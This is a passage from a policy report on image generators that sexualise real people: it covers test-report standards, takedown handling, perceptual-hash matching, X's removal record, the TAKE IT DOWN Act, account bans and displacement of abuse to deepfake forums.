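Test results also go out of date quickly, and newer models don't always do better. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated their spring tests of six image generators for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, and found real safety improvements at only one company. The tests covered fake election pictures, but the same design would work just as well for sexualised ones. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a system card for Images 2.6, so the September figures are for an earlier product.

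### What a believable test report must state

A reader should be able to find the following in any report that claims an image generator is safe:

- The date, the exact version, the route, the preset, the country and the type of account. A result for a website does not cover the app.
- Who ran the test, who paid for it, and what access the company gave or refused.
- How many different requests of each kind the testers sent, how they chose them, and how often they repeated each one.
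- The definition of "sexualised", and whether the testers compared each edit with the first photograph.
- Who or what graded the pictures, how often human graders disagreed, and how many failures the grading software missed on a checked sample.
- The number of failures and wrongful refusals, with the number of tests behind each. Percentages alone hide small samples. Where there were no failures, the report should give the upper limit.
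- Separate results for women and men, for edited photographs, and for each route.
- How much effort skilled testers put into breaking the safeguards, what they achieved, and whether the company fixed the problem and passed a repeat test.
- Whose faces the testers used, what those people agreed to, and what happened to the pictures afterwards.

The report should describe successful abusive requests only in general terms. The testers can give the exact wording to the company privately, so it can fix the weakness before others learn to use it.

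## Handling reports, removal and repeat offenders

Even a generator that does well in tests will sometimes sexualise a real person, and the person in the picture is often the first to notice. The company then has to block access to the picture, help that person, and stop the same request from working again.

### Receiving a report

A report form should ask for very little. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, written for the American removal law, requires a signature, enough information to find the picture, a brief good-faith statement that the person did not consent, and contact details. It doesn't list proof of identity or an account of how the picture was made, which a victim usually can't give.

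A company that runs a generator can ask for even less, because it can look up the request, the supplied photograph and the account in its own records. It needs only a link to the picture or a copy of it, and a way to reply. The form should also have an option for pictures that are sexualised but not nude, such as an office photograph altered to show a woman in a fetish costume.

People also need to be able to find and use the form. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* reports that the social network Bluesky seemed to accept the form only from people with an account, and that advertisements for paid removal services can push official forms down the search results.

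Easy reporting encourages false reports. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the American law's short deadline, large fines and protection for platforms that remove too much create a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. Pfefferkorn worries about malicious reports against trans people, sex workers and political speech. A reasonable compromise for a generator company is to hide a reported picture at once and have a person review it within a day. Hiding it at once matters because the harm to a victim whose colleagues see a fake can't be undone. If the picture turns out to be legitimate, such as a caricature of a president, the company can restore it with little loss to the user.

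### From removal to repair

After hiding the picture, the company should work through these steps:

1. Save a sealed copy before deleting anything, together with the request, the supplied photograph, the account details, the time and the version of the model. Only a few staff should be able to open it.
2. Find the copies and the related pictures. The company's records can show everything that users made from the same photograph, including pictures the victim hasn't discovered.
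3. Tell the victim what the company found, what it removed, what it left up and why, and how to get the evidence.
4. Decide what to do about the account.
5. Repeat the request on every route to the model, work out which safeguard failed, and fix it on all of them.
6. Add the request and some close variations to the regular tests.

Victims often want the picture deleted entirely, but a company that deletes everything may destroy the only proof of who made it. Techdirt reports that police have arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after reports from X. For pictures of adults, it seems a fair compromise to keep the evidence for a fixed period, which the victim can extend if she goes to the police or to court.

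Some victims will never report a picture because they don't know it exists. When Grok edits a photograph in a reply on X, the company knows which account posted the original and could notify that account. When a user uploads a photograph privately, the company usually doesn't know who is in the picture, and searching for that person by face would create a new privacy problem.

When the company repeats the request, it should also try other garments and poses, because a fix can be too literal. Grok, for example, supplied leotards instead of bikinis.

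### How fingerprint matching works

A removed picture can return when someone uploads a saved copy. Platforms look for such copies using hashes, which are short codes calculated from a picture. The simplest kind of hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash gives similar pictures similar codes, so it can also find slightly altered copies.

PDQ is a perceptual hash that Meta developed and released as open source, according to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*. In outline, the program shrinks the picture to a small grey version and measures 256 broad patterns of light and dark. It records a 1 for each measurement above the middle value and a 0 for each one below. To compare two pictures, it counts the positions where their codes differ:

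distance = number of the 256 digits that differ

The platform treats two pictures as a match if the number of digits that differ is below a threshold, say about 30. Two unrelated pictures will differ in roughly 128 digits by chance. A resized copy differs in only a few, because the program shrinks every picture before measuring it. Cropping or mirroring changes many more digits and can prevent a match.

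A newly generated picture of the same woman in a different pose and room has a different pattern of light and dark, so its fingerprint is about as far from the old one as that of a picture of a stranger. If an edit to a real photograph changes only the clothes, however, the fingerprint may stay close to the original's. A threshold loose enough to catch every such edit could also block the innocent original, which the victim may still have on her own profile.

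StopNCII, a service run by the British charity SWGfL, lets victims use fingerprints without sending anyone the picture. *How StopNCII.org Works* describes the process. The victim selects the picture on her own device, which calculates the fingerprint and sends only that. She gets a case number and a PIN, which StopNCII can't recover if she loses them. Participating platforms then look for matches. A match doesn't automatically lead to removal. SWGfL says each platform checks the picture against its own policy.

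The victim needs a copy of the fake to make a fingerprint, but much of this material circulates in private groups that she can't enter. Platforms outside the scheme won't check for the fingerprint. Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* says that StopNCII doesn't work for AI-generated images. This is doubtful, since StopNCII invites people in its instructions to select "any intimate image(s)/video(s)" and the fingerprint is calculated the same way for a fake.

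Fingerprints can therefore slow the spread of a known picture, but a generator can make a new one in seconds, and catching a new picture requires a classifier.

A generator company can use fingerprints more effectively by applying them to the photographs that users supply. An abuser may make 50 different fakes from one holiday photo, but the original photo stays the same. After a confirmed report, the company could store that photo's fingerprint and refuse any further change to the person's clothes, body or pose in it. An abuser could switch to another photo, so the company would still need the general rule against sexualised edits.

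### What X did with reports in 2024

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested how X responded to reports. They generated 50 realistic nude pictures of people who don't exist and posted them from ten accounts. They reported 25 as non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement, then waited three weeks.

| Type of report | Pictures removed | Time taken | Accounts temporarily suspended |
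|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | 25 of 25 | Within 25 hours | 5 of 5 |
| Non-consensual nudity | 0 of 25 | No response in three weeks | 0 of 5 |

Even with no removals in 25 reports, the true removal rate could have been as high as 11% if the reports were independent. They were not fully independent, because each account had posted several of the pictures, so the uncertainty is larger. Still, chance can't plausibly explain a difference of 25 to zero. The researchers attribute it to the law, since American copyright law required platforms to act promptly on a valid notice, while no federal law at the time required them to remove intimate images.

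Copyright is still a poor tool for victims. The copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it, so a woman may have a claim over a fake made from her selfie but not over one made from a friend's picture of her. To make a claim, she also has to give her full name and address. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the copyright law ineffective for this purpose, despite its perfect record in the audit.

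### What has changed since the removal duty began

The audit is now out of date because, since 19 May 2026, American platforms have had to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline. By the last check, it had found some way to report intimate fakes on all except Apple's App Store. X had added an option to report content under the new law.

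The Federal Trade Commission can also now act when a platform doesn't respond to a report. It has set up a complaints website and sent warning letters, according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act’s Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims to use that site if a platform had done nothing after 48 hours. Pfefferkorn expects enforcement to be uneven, with few consequences for platforms close to the administration, particularly X.

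This evidence shows that victims have more places to complain, but not that platforms remove the pictures. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the audit under the new rules. Platforms could supply the missing figures, and Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* calls on them to report how their removal systems are working. The most useful figures would be the share of valid requests met within 48 hours, the typical time taken, and the number of removals later reversed.

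The duty doesn't cover most pictures like the bikini edits of January 2026, so their victims still depend on each company's own policy, as victims of nude images did in 2024.

### How much account bans would help

The study of Grok's public replies gives some idea of what bans could achieve. Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 confirmed cases to 839 users, 4.2% of the users in the sample who had asked for an image.

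| Users | Number of users | Cases | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine most active | 9 | about 310 | 20.3% |
| Others seen more than once | 161 | about 547 | 35.9% |
| Seen once | 669 | 669 | 43.8% |

If X had banned every user immediately after their first confirmed case and none had returned, the 839 first cases would still have happened but the other 687 would not, a reduction of 45%. If X had banned users only after three cases, the nine most active would have made 27 pictures between them instead of about 310.

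These figures may understate the value of bans, because someone who appears once in a sample may have done the same thing many times outside it. If the sample had caught one conversation in ten, a user with five cases would have had a 41% chance of appearing in it, and four out of five such users who appeared would have done so only once. However, banned users can open new accounts. A paid subscription makes this more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

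The company should have a person check the evidence before a ban, since 42% of the automatic flags in this study were wrong. It can switch off image editing for the account in the meantime. If an ordinary request produces a topless image of a singer, the company is at fault and should not count the request against the user. It should count refused requests that plainly ask to undress someone, because a user who tries 20 wordings may find one that works.

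Even perfect bans would have prevented fewer than half of the cases, so bans can't make up for a generator that produces the images abusers ask for.

### Whether the abuse moves elsewhere

People who lose access to one service may go to another. When Reddit banned its main deepfake community in February 2018, many members moved to a new site called MrDeepFakes, according to Ding and colleagues. MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025 after a company it relied on withdrew its service.

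Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened next on 4chan and two other forums, which they call Websites A and B. The House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act a week before the site closed, so they treated the two events as one shock. For each section of a forum devoted to fakes, they built a comparison from its other pornographic sections:

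expected activity = w₁ × section 1 + w₂ × section 2 + …

The weights (w₁, w₂ and so on) are zero or more and add up to 1. The researchers chose them so that the mixture followed the fakes section as closely as possible before the shock. Any later gap between actual and expected activity is the estimated effect.

They repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if it had been the target, to judge whether a gap could be due to chance. The p-value is the share of sections that departed from their expected path at least as sharply as the actual target did.

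| Forum and section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |
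| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |

The 4chan result isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though with only ten sections to compare, the lowest possible p-value was 0.100. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts there, 86.1% asked for a sexual fake. Requesters often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

This is good evidence that the shock did not suppress activity on these forums, but weaker evidence that the extra activity came from displaced MrDeepFakes users, because the researchers did not track individuals across sites. On Website A the rise began in March, before either event, which they suggest could reflect anticipation of the law or a British compliance deadline. Image generators were also improving quickly in 2025. Better generators would increase activity in a section for fakes much more than in one for ordinary pornography,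 so comparing the two sections can't control for that effect.

The data also end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to remove anything under the Act. The study therefore tests the effects of a law's announcement and the loss of one site, and provides little evidence on whether the 48-hour duty works.

Ding and colleagues explain why closing a single site might achieve so little. They identify 11 kinds of technology that support intimate fakes:

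- for making them: training datasets, models, and the apps and websites built on models
- for distributing them: the sites and channels where people share the pictures
- for finding them: deepfake communities, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores
- for keeping the services running: developer platforms and critical service providers
- for making money: payment processors

If the authorities close a sharing site, the models and communities remain, and somebody can open another. Cutting off hosting, domain names or payments may affect many sites at once, but their owners can look for less scrupulous suppliers.

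Prosecutors have begun seizing the domains of sites that publish sexual fakes. In June 2026 federal authorities seized two domains that had published hundreds of thousands of sexual fakes of famous women, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. On 14 September the Manhattan District Attorney's Office's *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026) announced a larger seizure, under a court order, of sites that had sold or published fakes of about 1,200 people, overwhelmingly women and mostly public figures.

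*Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026) reports that the case began with one woman's complaint. No one had been charged when District Attorney Alvin Bragg's office announced the seizures, and Bragg acknowledged that many similar sites were still running. Seizing a domain takes away a site's address, but its owners may still have the files. The office says it will watch for the sites' return under other names. *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* (Greig, 2026) reports that some victims had not known that anything could be done. The publicity may therefore lead to more complaints, even if some of the sites come back.

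### Abuse that an easy tool creates

The forums attract people who are already committed to making or collecting fakes. A general-purpose generator also reaches people who would never look for a specialist site. Some of them may stop when it refuses, in which case the restriction prevents abuse instead of moving it elsewhere.

Grok's history supports this argument. Nudification sites and open-weight models were available throughout 2025, yet Grok's output rose fourteenfold around the time X added its edit button. People are unlikely to have been making millions of similar sexualised pictures elsewhere before then.

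Some users surely moved to other tools, but probably not enough to cancel the benefit of closing Grok's public account to such requests. In Oh's count from early January, Grok made 6,700 such images an hour. If each of the five leading specialist sites made 79 an hour, their combined output would have had to grow about eighteenfold to replace Grok's. That much growth seems unlikely, especially since many users had asked Grok for bikinis as a public joke or humiliation, which a private nudification site can't provide.

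In January, X applied the block only in some countries. Researchers could measure its effect by comparing visits to nudification sites from those countries with visits from the rest, before and after the block. A rise only in the blocked countries would suggest that some of the abuse had moved to these sites, and the size of the rise would show how much.
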